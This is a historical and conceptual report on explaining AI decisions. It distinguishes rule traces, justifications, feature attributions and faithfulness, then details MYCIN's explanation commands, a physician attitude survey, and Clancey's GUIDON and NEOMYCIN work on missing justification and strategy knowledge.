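# Explaining AI decisions: from expert-system explanation facilities to DARPA's XAI program and mechanistic interpretability

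## What counts as explaining a machine's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research concerned with telling people why an AI system produced a particular output. Researchers took up the problem in the 1970s for advice programs built from hand-written rules, and they still work on it for language models with billions of numerical parameters. Over that time, "explanation" has meant very different things. Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) complained in *Interpretable machine learning* that researchers had put one label on visualisations, sentences and equations, so it was unclear what the methods had in common or how to choose between them.

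### One recommendation, several questions

Suppose a hospital doctor enters into a program the age, temperature, laboratory results and penicillin allergy of a patient with a bloodstream infection. The program recommends an antibiotic, drug B, and the doctor asks why.

She may want to know which steps the program took. The answer might be that it applied a rule listing the usual drugs for blood infections, then a rule excluding penicillins for allergic patients, which left drug B. This is a rule trace. It doesn't explain why anyone should accept the rules. If she wants to know that, she needs a medical reason, which is that penicillins can cause a dangerous immune reaction in an allergic patient. This is a justification, and it could be sound even if the program had reached drug B another way.

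Or she may want to know which facts about this patient made the difference, for instance that the allergy did and the age did not. A feature attribution answers this by giving each part of the input a score. If she is going to use the program every day, she also needs to know when it will be wrong, for instance that it does badly on newborns because its makers had records only of adults. That knowledge becomes part of her mental model, her understanding of how the program works and what it will do next. A good mental model lets her rely on the program when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate trust. An engineer might instead ask which internal parts of the program register the allergy and how they affect the recommendation.

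All of these answers could be true at once, and having one seldom supplies the rest. Researchers have classified these questions before, but they don't agree on the terms. According to Chari, Gruen and colleagues (2020), in *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, a "why" explanation in the era of rule-based programs gave the justification for a conclusion, and a "how" explanation gave the trace. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, instead uses "why" to ask which regularity in the outside world the system's behaviour follows. His example is a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network trained to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones. Its training photographs showed friendly tanks in sunshine and enemy tanks under cloud, so it learned to sort the pictures by weather. A list of every calculation inside that network would completely answer "how" without mentioning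 the weather.

### Rules and networks

What an explanation can draw on depends on how the program works, and two designs matter most here.

A rule program consists of if-then statements that a person wrote, such as "if the patient is allergic to penicillin, then exclude all penicillins". Separate software checks which conditions hold and draws the conclusions, so each step corresponds to one of the written statements. One rule's conclusion can satisfy another's condition. When the rules come from human specialists and the program gives advice, it is an expert system.

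A neural network contains no such sentences. It takes in numbers, the inputs, and passes them through layers of small calculating elements. Those between the input and the output are the hidden units. Take one hidden unit with two inputs: degrees of fever, here 2, and penicillin allergy, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Each connection carries a number, its weight. With weights of 0.5 and −0.8 the unit computes

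0.5 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2

and then applies a fixed function, commonly one that replaces a negative total with zero. The result, 0.2, is the unit's activation for this patient. (Without the allergy it would be 1.) The next layer takes these activations as its own inputs, and the last layer produces a score for each drug.

Nobody chooses the 0.5 or the −0.8 by hand; they result from training, which starts from arbitrary weights. Software runs the network on a past case, compares the output with the correct answer, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this over a great many cases. A learned model is one whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data in this way. Some learned models are simple enough to read, but large networks are not. The readable ones include short decision trees, which are series of yes-or-no questions, and logistic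 regressions, which turn one weighted sum of the inputs into a probability.

Zednik points out that developers choose a network's layout, training procedure and data, and can normally look up every weight afterwards. But the weights act on one another in nonlinear ways, which makes it almost impossible to follow how a given input produces a given output, and what the network represents often does not correspond to any single weight. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) adopts this sense of "black box", which covers all but the very simplest networks, including those whose weights are all open to inspection.

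### Three questions to ask of any explanation

Because explanations vary this much, it helps to ask what each kind explains, who it is for, and what would show it to be false.

It is easy to mistake what an explanation is about, as a well-known medical case shows. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes how researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. They found that one of these, a readable, rule-based model, treated patients with a history of asthma as low-risk. They feared that their neural network might contain similar patterns that nobody could see, so they chose a more transparent model. The asthma pattern was real, however. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* (2023) explains that hospitals were more likely to send pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive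 care, so more of them survived. The model correctly predicted what happens to such patients under the usual treatment, but doctors wanted to know what would happen if they sent a patient home.

So the rule was a good explanation of the model but a poor explanation of asthma. Murdoch and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. A model may misdescribe the world, which they call a failure of predictive accuracy, or an explanation may misdescribe the model, a failure of descriptive accuracy. This distinction does not fully cover the pneumonia case, where the prediction was accurate but the users were asking a different question.

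*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine learning system: those who create it, those who operate it, those who make decisions with its output, those affected by the decisions, those whose data trained it, and those who examine it. In the antibiotic case, the doctor operates the program and the patient is affected by the result. It is less clear who makes the decision, because the doctor is responsible for the treatment but the patient has to agree to it. Tomsett and colleagues report that they argued about this among themselves. People in different roles also need different explanations. Chari and colleagues imagine a physician who wants to see how an unusual recommendation fits with known biology, a patient who needs the basics of the condition and what is particular to their own situation, and an administrator who wants to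 know about possible bias. A safety researcher, who is one of the examiners, may be much less interested in this patient than in what the program might do in cases nobody has tried yet. It is hard to judge whether an explanation method has succeeded without knowing who it is for, and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) observes that these methods often fail to identify their intended user.

Researchers have paid the least attention to what makes an explanation false. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that work on interpreting neural networks relied too heavily on intuition, with pictures and examples that felt illuminating but ruled nothing out. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023) still listed the lack of clear criteria for when an explanation is incorrect among the field's open problems.

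Different explanations of the antibiotic program call for different evidence. A rule trace is false if the program did not apply the rules listed. Only medical evidence, not facts about the program, can overturn a justification. To test the claim that the allergy mattered most, one can delete the allergy from the record and run the program again. If the program still recommends drug B, the claim is doubtful but not refuted, since a second fact in the record might have been enough to exclude penicillins by itself. A claim about when the program errs can be tested by counting errors. A claim about an internal part requires an intervention, which means changing the part on purpose and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

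Passing a test means little if a false explanation would have passed it too. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, give a toy example from machine translation. In the training sentences every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and one unit in the network activates whenever the translation is masculine. The unit could be responding to "doctor", which would suggest a biased model, or to "man", which would not. Sentences like those in training can't show which, so researchers need one about a man who is not a doctor. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) raises the same concern by asking researchers how likely their method would be to detect that a supposed mechanism was absent. It suggests testing methods on systems whose design is already known.

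### Faithful, understandable, convincing

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the system actually computed. Faithfulness is separate from whether people can follow the explanation and whether they believe it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and complain that many researchers conflate the two.

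A printout of every weight and activation behind the choice of drug B would be perfectly faithful, but no doctor could use it. The asthma rule was faithful and easy to read, yet no physician would have accepted it as a guide to treatment. An explanation can also be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe adding a second program, trained on reasons that people have written, to write a reason for each decision. Its reasons will sound right because it is trained to imitate human ones, but nothing ties them to the computation that produced the decision. Such an explanation may be the worst kind to have if a judge weighing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

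Making an explanation easier to follow can make it less faithful to the model. Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, gives the example of a decision tree that is fitted to imitate a complex model and comes out forty levels deep. Researchers cut it to ten levels so that people can read it, which Herman counts as a step from description towards persuasion. "Persuasion" seems a harsh word, but the short tree does match the model less closely than the long one, and a reader who sees only the short tree cannot tell by how much.

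Readers' satisfaction is also no substitute for faithfulness. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) asked 189 people to choose the best age for hypothetical Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. After each practice case, one group read a real reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get larger monthly payments. A second group read text that only restated that the recommended age was best, and a third read no explanation. On a later test without help, their average errors were 2.52, 3.05 and 2.87 years respectively. The group given real reasons clearly did better than the group given empty ones. It also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than the group given no explanation, but the difference in average error between those two groups could have been chance. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally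 satisfied with the program that provided them. The experimenters wrote all the texts, so the study is evidence about readers, not about any explanation method. In the *HIVE* (2021) study, participants found 60% of visual explanations convincing when the image classifier's prediction was wrong.

Better performance by users does not show that an explanation is faithful to the system's reasoning either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the punctuation and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because people who could recognise the model's true reasoning would not need the explanation.

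The replacement is less clear. Researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deleting the supposedly important words and checking whether the output changes. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) objects that the usual tests of explanations in ordinary language check only whether a model's outputs agree with one another, not the computation inside the model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Jacovi and Goldberg add that an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so a determined critic will always find a case where the two differ. They propose that researchers ask how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. This standard is more useful, provided that someone can say how much unfaithfulness is acceptable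 for a given use.

### Terms and dates

"Explainable" and "interpretable" have no agreed meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg use them interchangeably, while Tomsett and colleagues use "explainability" for what a system can provide and "interpretability" for what a person gets out of it. In this report, an explanation is any account meant to tell a person why a system gave its output, and a system is explainable if people can obtain such an account by some means. "Interpretable" is narrower and describes a model that a person can read as it stands, such as a short list of rules. "Mechanistic interpretability" keeps its established meaning of research that studies a neural network's weights and internal activity to try to find the computation it has learned, even though these networks are not interpretable in the narrower sense.

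The main kinds of explanation appeared roughly in the order below, and the later ones did not replace the earlier ones. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, treats the systems of the 1970s and 1980s as a first generation of explainable AI.

- 1970s: MYCIN, an expert system for medical diagnosis, can report the rules behind its advice.
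- 1980s: Critics object that such a report omits the reasons for the rules and takes little account of who is asking.
- 1990s: Researchers try to extract readable rules from trained neural networks.
- 2010s: Feature attribution spreads, to the point where "explanation" of a neural network most often means a method of this kind, as Davies and Khakzar recount.
- 2017–2021: DARPA runs its Explainable AI program, with learned models as its subject and human users as its audience.
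- From 2020: Chris Olah and other researchers look inside networks for circuits, sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable step.

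## Explanation as a record of the rules used: MYCIN

MYCIN is an expert system that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics, at first for bacterial infections of the blood. *Production Rules as a Representation for a Knowledge-Based Consultation Program* (Davis, Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1975) explains why doctors needed this advice. It reports that a quarter of Americans had received penicillin in one then-recent year, and that almost 90% of those prescriptions were unnecessary. Doctors also had to choose drugs early. A laboratory might see bacteria growing in a specimen within 12 hours, but it needed 24 to 48 hours or more to identify them.

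Davis and colleagues wanted MYCIN to give coherent explanations rather than be a "black box" that printed orders for the doctor to follow. They say this was perhaps their main reason for using written rules instead of relying entirely on statistics. ARPA, as DARPA was then called, provided part of their funding.

### From a goal to a question

MYCIN had about 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978. Each rule was a short piece of code in the programming language LISP, with a premise of one or more clauses and an action. RULE009 has two clauses, `(SAME CNTXT GRAM GRAMNEG)` and `(SAME CNTXT MORPH COCCUS)`, and the action `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. CNTXT stands for whichever organism the program is working on. The rule means that if a standard dye test (the Gram stain) is negative and the organism is round, there is strong evidence (0.8 on a scale that runs up to 1) that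 it is *Neisseria*. SAME and CONCLUDE are primitives, the fixed building blocks of the rule language. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reports that there were only 60 primitives and that each rule used just a few.

The program works backwards from a goal, a method known as backward chaining. To identify an organism, for example, it fetches every rule that can conclude something about identity and checks each rule's clauses. If a clause depends on a missing fact, finding that fact becomes a new goal, and the program fetches the rules for it. If the rules cannot establish the fact, the program asks the doctor. For laboratory results, which the doctor probably has to hand, it asks first and tries the rules only if she doesn't know.

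Two details make the search more thorough. If a clause requires the organism to be *E. coli*, the program tries to find the organism's identity, not merely whether it is *E. coli*. According to Davis and colleagues, this kept questions on one topic together, though the program occasionally collected information that nobody needed. The program also applies every relevant rule instead of stopping at the first that succeeds, unless one settles the question with certainty.

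Most medical rules settle nothing with certainty, so each conclusion carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true). The 0.8 in RULE009 is the certainty that the conclusion would deserve if the premise were definitely true. Usually the premise is itself uncertain. The program then gives the whole premise the certainty of its weakest clause and, provided that this exceeds 0.2, calculates

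certainty of the conclusion = certainty of the weakest clause × certainty factor of the rule.

Several rules can support one conclusion. In a consultation that Scott and colleagues published, the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules in turn raised the running total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. MYCIN collects evidence against a conclusion separately and subtracts it. If the final figure lies between −0.2 and 0.2, the program treats the answer as unknown.

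These numbers do not behave like probabilities. MYCIN gave the same organism 0.74 for *E. coli* and 0.7 for *Bacteroides*, although it could not be both, and the probabilities of two exclusive alternatives cannot add up to more than 1. Heckerman and Shortliffe later described the scheme's limitations in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* and recommended belief networks, a similar representation with a firm basis in probability theory.

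### Turning a run into text

To explain a run, the software needs the rules in English and a record of how it used them. It produces the English from templates. Each primitive has a template with blanks for its arguments, and each medical property has a stock phrase. Shortliffe's *Details of the Consultation System* gives the phrase for identity as "the identity of *", and the program replaces the asterisk with the organism's name. Every rule is built from the same few primitives, so the programmers could describe each primitive once and never had to write an explanation for a new rule.

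The record is the history tree, in which each node represents a goal and shows how the program pursued it, whether by asking the doctor or by trying rules. The tree also records whether each rule succeeded and, if it failed, why. When checking a rule creates a new goal, the program places that goal's node beneath the node containing the rule. A path up the tree therefore leads from any question on the screen to the purpose of the whole consultation.

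MYCIN's reasoning status checker gives the doctor two commands for moving along these paths during the consultation. WHY moves up the tree from the current question, and HOW moves down from anything the program has mentioned.

### The consultation at question 15

In an example from Scott and colleagues, the doctor has answered fourteen questions when MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. MYCIN has to ask because it has no rule for working this out, and the doctor types WHY in response.

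The program first restates her question in full, because a bare "why" could mean several things. It then states the goal one level up, to find the organism's category, and displays RULE037, which links this goal to the program's own question. It sorts the rule's clauses into those it has established and those it still has to check. It has established that the organism is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and "facultative" (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family that includes *E. coli*, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

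The doctor types WHY again, this time to ask why the category matters. The program moves up one level and displays RULE003, which uses the category to identify the organism. Given that the culture came from a normally sterile part of the body, the rule selects members of the category that respond to air as this organism does, and treats each match as strong evidence (0.9) of the organism's identity.

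Each line of these answers is numbered so that the doctor can ask about it. When she types HOW 1.3 to ask how the program concluded that the organism was facultative, it goes down the tree to RULE027, which had given 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing without oxygen). When she types HOW 1.1, about the Gram stain, the program replies that she supplied it herself at question 11.

She now has enough to work out a figure that none of the answers contains. Suppose she replies that the infection did not come from the hospital, and that she has no doubts about this, the Gram stain or the organism's shape. The clauses of RULE037 then have certainties of 1, 1, 0.8 and 1. The weakest is 0.8, so the certainty that RULE037 gives to Enterobacteriaceae is

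0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

The first WHY displayed 0.8 beside that conclusion. This is the rule's own certainty factor, which would apply to this patient only if every clause were certain, but the display listed the doubtful clause simply as established. A doctor who stopped there could easily mistake 0.8 for the program's confidence about her patient. Nothing in the answers is false, but getting the correct figure requires a second command and a multiplication.

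### Questions in ordinary English

WHY and HOW dealt with the line of reasoning in progress. For anything else, the doctor could type a question in English to the general question answerer, during the consultation or afterwards. Scott and colleagues admit that its handling of English was crude. It had a dictionary of about 1,400 words from the field of infectious disease. It replaced each word with a standard synonym and compared the result with about 50 patterns to identify the type of question. It then looked for words that pointed to particular medical properties or rules. This worked tolerably well because the field's vocabulary is small and technical.

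The question then went to a "specialist", a routine that could answer one type of question. If a doctor asked which rules could identify an organism as *Neisseria*, the specialist took the stored list of rules that conclude something about identity. It used the template for CONCLUDE to find where each rule's action names the organism, and kept the rules that have *Neisseria* there. It ignored the premises because a rule's conclusion is in its action.

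Some of MYCIN's specialists could explain why something had not happened, which is often what a doctor wants to know when she disagrees. When a user asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, MYCIN replied that only RULE033 could have identified the organism as streptococcus. On request, it added that the rule required a round organism and this one was a rod. When a user asked how it had used the organism's response to oxygen, it listed three rules that used the fact, five that failed because of it, and nine more that would have used it but had not succeeded. It offered to explain each of those nine failures.

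To answer such questions, the specialist had to search the history tree for failures as well as successes, and it needed information about what can stop a rule from succeeding. The doctor could not ask whether two organisms were the same, and had to ask for the identity of each and compare them herself. The program also did not keep track of the conversation, so each question had to spell out everything it referred to.

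### Why the trace is faithful, and what it takes for granted

A MYCIN trace is unlikely to list rules the program did not apply, because LISP runs each rule's premise and action directly and the translation routine generates the English from the same code. There is no separate description of the rule that could become out of date. Shortliffe gives an earlier version of RULE037, which tested whether the organism was aerobic and did not mention hospitals. When somebody rewrote the rule, the English changed with it. The program also builds the history tree during the consultation rather than reconstructing it afterwards.

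These explanations were faithful only for the parts of MYCIN's reasoning that were written as rules. The procedure that chose the final drugs was originally ordinary LISP code, which the explanation routines could not read, and one of Clancey's early interests in the project was how to turn it into rules. Davis and colleagues describe a smaller case. MYCIN asked about cultures that grew bacteria before it asked about those that did not, and at first this preference was hidden in how the programmers had ordered the code. They later wrote it as a "meta-rule", a rule about which other rules to try first, so that the program could display it like any other rule.

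The specialists are a weaker point because they could read the rules, but Scott and colleagues did not try to have them read the interpreter, the software that decides which rules to try and when. Instead, programmers wrote their own understanding of the interpreter into each specialist. MYCIN relied on that understanding when it answered that it had never had reason to look for some fact. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the specialists, the answers could have become wrong without any warning to the user.

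The trace also depends on the rules being in the user's terms. Scott and colleagues state that printing a rule explains an action only if the rule adequately shows why the program took it. Davis and colleagues thought that MYCIN's rules met this condition because they used concepts common in the field. This is reasonable for a specialist in infectious disease, who knows why a facultative, Gram-negative rod from outside the hospital suggests the Enterobacteriaceae and needs only to see that the program took the same step. But RULE037 doesn't explain the connection to a doctor who doesn't already know it.

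### From a debugging command to a standard feature

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter in the retrospective volume *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (edited by Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984), calls explanation an early major goal of the Stanford group but says that it was not a primary focus of the original conception. The chapter adds that the group could no longer recall when the idea first came up. The 1975 paper suggests instead that the group had planned it from the start.

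MYCIN's explanation facility began as a debugging aid. Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed, in LISP, the rule behind the current question. At its weekly meetings, the group realized that showing the same rule in English would help a doctor understand why the question was being asked, so they devised a way to translate the rules. When the group's first journal article appeared in 1973, MYCIN's explanations were still limited to displaying these translated rules.

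In the same year Gorry, who had worked at MIT on a program that advised on acute kidney failure, published an essay that greatly impressed the Stanford group. His program made good decisions, but he argued that for experts to use and improve such a program, it had to explain its actions in terms a physician could understand and identify the steps and facts it had used, so that the expert could correct them. The Stanford group thought that this applied equally to doctors who only wanted advice, and recognised that RULE did not meet these requirements.

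Randall Davis extended the work in TEIRESIAS, his thesis program, which helped experts correct MYCIN's rules and add new ones. He turned RULE into WHY, added HOW, and built the history tree that let a user follow the reasoning up to the main goal. Shortliffe wrote the first question answerer, and Carli Scott expanded it, initially as a master's project. By late 1976 the group considered the explanation features highly polished.

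The MYCIN group also built EMYCIN, a tool for making expert systems in other subjects. It kept the explanation features almost unchanged, because the templates and the history tree did not depend on what the rules were about. By 1982 Clark and McCabe had shown how to provide WHY and HOW in another programming language, Prolog. Software companies later sold similar tools, or "shells", to customers who supplied their own rules.

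### What physicians said they wanted

The group had assumed that doctors would not accept a program that could not explain itself, and some years later two of its members looked for evidence. Teach and Shortliffe, in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, report on 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 had replied to a questionnaire that went to 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated doctors, none of whom chose to take the course. (*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* gives the total as 200, apparently in error.)

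The questionnaire asked which of eight computer applications the physicians would accept and what effects they expected on medicine. It also asked them to rate 15 statements about what a consultation program should be able to do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). These are some of the average ratings for the 15 statements:

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
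| be portable and available at any time | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

The physicians rated explanation most important, well ahead of freedom from error, which on average they did not consider necessary. Half of those who took the course filled in the questionnaire again afterwards. Their demands had risen overall, but the relative importance of the items had not changed.

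Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a program that gave dogmatic advice even if its diagnoses were impressively accurate. Their figures do not fully support this. Physicians could easily agree that a program should explain itself, because they did not have to choose between an accurate program that gave no explanations and a less accurate one that did. The low ratings for perfection are also ambiguous, since a physician who thinks that a program need not be infallible may still want it to be right nearly always. The physicians also did not judge MYCIN's own explanations, so their preference for explanations in general is weak evidence about how they would have rated MYCIN's.

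The sample also limits the survey's conclusions, because both groups came largely from academic medicine. Teach and Shortliffe say that they therefore cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, but later in the same chapter they see no reason to expect a national survey to differ markedly. The first statement seems safer. Still, the survey is reasonable evidence that doctors around one large medical centre wanted explanations.

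### Five reasons to explain

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* lists five overlapping reasons for wanting an expert system to explain its reasoning: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. MYCIN's trace serves some of these purposes better than others.

A record of the rules used suits debugging best, because the system's builders know what the rules mean and a faithful record will show them which one misfired. It also helps with understanding, which in the chapter means that both builders and users should know what is in the rules and how the program is using them.

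The chapter links acceptance closely to persuasion. If users follow how the program reaches its conclusions in several test cases and find the process reasonable, they are more likely to trust it in new ones. That may well be so, but for their trust to be appropriate, they would also have to notice when the rules do not fit a new case. Persuasion concerns the individual recommendation. A physician is morally and legally responsible for what she does to a patient, so she must understand the advice well enough to justify acting on it. A trace helps her if it reveals a step she knows is wrong, but it gives her no further argument for a step that is merely unfamiliar.

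The difficulty became plainest in education. A specialist may need only a reminder of a rule, but one cannot assume that a student already knows most of the rules. In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the Stanford group reviewed cases where MYCIN had answered users' questions badly. Some failures came from misreading what the user meant, since a simple question could mean four or five different things depending on what the person already knew. Many others occurred because the program had no record of why a rule's conclusion follows from its premise. Clancey did the most to identify this problem, and Swartout tackled it in a different way.

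## Justification, strategy and the listener: what a rule trace leaves out

Clancey's work on this problem began with one of MYCIN's simplest rules, which excludes the antibiotic tetracycline for young children. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls that he joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew all the words but could not see why the rule was correct. He also wondered how anyone could say that MYCIN was reasoning if it did not understand the rule either.

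For his thesis, Clancey built GUIDON, a program that taught medical students from MYCIN's rules and was running by early 1979. *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons* (Clancey, 1986) describes how it took a student through a case that MYCIN could solve, supplied patient data on request and compared the student's hypotheses with MYCIN's conclusions. About 200 further rules governed the tutoring, such as when to summarise and when to ask for a hypothesis. These rules contained no medical knowledge, so getting GUIDON to teach structural engineering from another program's rules took only about an hour.

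The plan assumed that rules that could explain a recommendation to a doctor could also teach a student. In one session, a student suggested that *Neisseria* was causing a 34-year-old's infection and gave the patient's age as evidence. GUIDON answered that the age was not evidence for this, although MYCIN had a rule linking *Neisseria* to patients between 15 and 55. MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other clauses, so it had concluded nothing from the rule, and GUIDON had no way to identify age as the clause that mattered medically.

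In other rules, age is incidental. One rule links the bacterium *Diplococcus* to patients who are over 17 and alcoholic. Its age clause only stops the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. MYCIN stored both kinds of clause the same way. GUIDON's answer matched what MYCIN had concluded so far, but it corrected a student who had a good idea.

### Why no tetracycline?

Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the rule as "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." (His later papers put the age at seven.) The reasons behind it form a short chain:

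tetracycline in a young child → the drug binds to growing bones and teeth (chelation) → the teeth discolour permanently → this is an undesirable change to the body → do not give the drug.

MYCIN contained only the two ends of this chain. It could apply the rule correctly without the middle, but when a doctor asked about the rule, it could only display the rule itself.

The missing steps matter most when a doctor ought to break the rule. If a four-year-old has an infection that might be fatal and no other drug is available, the doctor should probably give tetracycline and accept the discoloured teeth. She can only work this out if she knows that the rule is there to protect teeth. Clancey also describes cases of meningitis that MYCIN's rules could not diagnose. People normally caught this form of the disease by visiting California's San Joaquin Valley, but freak winds had carried the organisms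 to people in the San Francisco Bay Area who had not been there. A human expert who knew how the infection reaches the body could make sense of these cases.

Clancey thinks that experts mostly don't use the middle steps that their rules leave out. When he asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, they often couldn't, or they answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. The middle steps are the same in every case, so an expert doesn't need to go through them each time. A justification is therefore usually not a more detailed trace, even of a human expert's reasoning.

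It is also hard to know where a justification should stop. Someone could ask how chelation works, and a few questions later the answer would involve chemical bonding. Clancey suggests that an explanation satisfies people when it reaches a pattern they already know. Most reasons for withholding an antibiotic involve an undesirable change to the body, such as blackened teeth, and people already understand why that is undesirable.

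Clancey wrote a program to try this idea on MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. It restated the evidence in each rule as a step in the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule about alcoholism, it printed that alcoholism gives organisms from the mouth and throat access to the lungs and also makes the patient more susceptible to infection. The reader still had to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat and that it travels from the lungs in the blood. He does not report testing these texts on students.

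A justification that appeals to a familiar pattern can satisfy its audience and support a correct rule without being true. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis because "bacteria eat glucose". Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it may be harmless in a lecture, and Clancey still considers it a useful way to remember the rule.

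### The steroids rule

RULE543 has four conditions: the infection is meningitis, there is only circumstantial evidence about its cause, it is bacterial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids. If all four hold, there is some evidence for *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*. Clancey used this rule to separate three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN lacked or left implicit. He called them support (which this report calls justification), structure and strategy.

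| | Tetracycline rule | Steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Support: why the rule is correct | The drug binds to growing teeth and discolours them | Steroids weaken the body's defences against bacteria that normally live in it |
| Structure: how its terms fit into wider categories | Age, like pregnancy, is a fact about the patient that can rule out a drug | Steroid use is one of several things that make a patient a "compromised host"; the three organisms are unusual causes of meningitis |
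| Strategy: when to think of it | When choosing treatment, consider the reasons against each drug | When forming a list of possible causes, look for factors that would broaden it |

MYCIN's rules had surprisingly large structural gaps. None of them explicitly recorded that *E. coli* is a bacterium. The program also had no term for leukopenia, a shortage of white blood cells, and its rule on the subject mentioned only a count below 2.5. A physician would recognize that count as leukopenia, infer weakened immunity, and think of infection by organisms already in the body. She would readily see that this rule and the steroids rule make much the same point, but MYCIN had no way to show the connection.

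Clancey also used these categories to sort the answers physicians gave when he asked why they had put a question to a patient. A physician might mention chelation, say that age is one of several contraindications, or describe when she goes through the contraindications. All of these are good answers to "why", but MYCIN couldn't give any of them.

### Questions in order of entry

Of the things a rule trace left out, strategy was the one whose absence users could see on the screen. In one consultation MYCIN asked, in this order, about surgery, neurosurgery, crowded living conditions, alcoholism, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, inflammation of the epiglottis, ear infection, removal of the spleen, and burns. The questions about alcoholism and the spleen both concerned *Diplococcus*, but three questions about a different organism separated them.

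WHY showed a doctor which rule needed the answer, but not why MYCIN was trying that rule at that point. Usually there was no medical reason. MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when somebody had entered the rules. The people who wrote the rules had not chosen this order. Better explanation software would not have helped, because the true answer was that one rule had a lower number than the other.

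The rule writers had, by contrast, chosen the order of clauses within a rule. They put "the infection is meningitis" before "the type is bacterial", so MYCIN first established that there was an infection, then what kind, then whether it was bacterial, and only then which bacteria to treat. Moving from the general to the specific is a sensible strategy, but no rule stated it. Clancey had to draw diagrams of how the rules called on one another before he could see it.

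Davis's meta-rules, which put some rules ahead of others, made part of the system's strategy explicit. One, for pelvic abscesses, placed rules mentioning Enterobacteriaceae before rules mentioning Gram-positive rods. Printing it would show a student the order, but not that Enterobacteriaceae cause these infections more often, or that it is generally wise to consider common causes first. A student who had learned that principle could apply it to other diseases, whereas the meta-rule covers only pelvic abscesses.

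### NEOMYCIN and the articulate teacher

In 1980, Clancey and Reed Letsinger began taping the interviews and classes of Tim Beckett, a physician known at Stanford as a good teacher. According to Clancey, Beckett interrupted a student who was asking whether gargling helped a sore throat and suggested a couple of general questions first, "rather than zeroing in". Another time, he warned students not to leave out "the important things on top". This advice contains almost no medicine and would be just as useful for another disease.

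NEOMYCIN, the program that came out of this work, stored this kind of advice separately from the medical facts. The facts included a classification of diseases and the relations among them, such as which causes of a disease are common, serious or unusual. The advice consisted of 75 metarules, grouped into 29 tasks such as testing a hypothesis or refining it. Unlike Davis's meta-rules, these did not mention organisms or infections.

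One metarule, for example, is to pursue any unusual causes of the current hypothesis. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program finds Gram-negative rods among the unusual causes and adds them to its list. A low white cell count would be evidence for these organisms, but the program first asks whether the patient is a compromised host, as a physician might, because a "no" to this broader question can make several narrower ones unnecessary.

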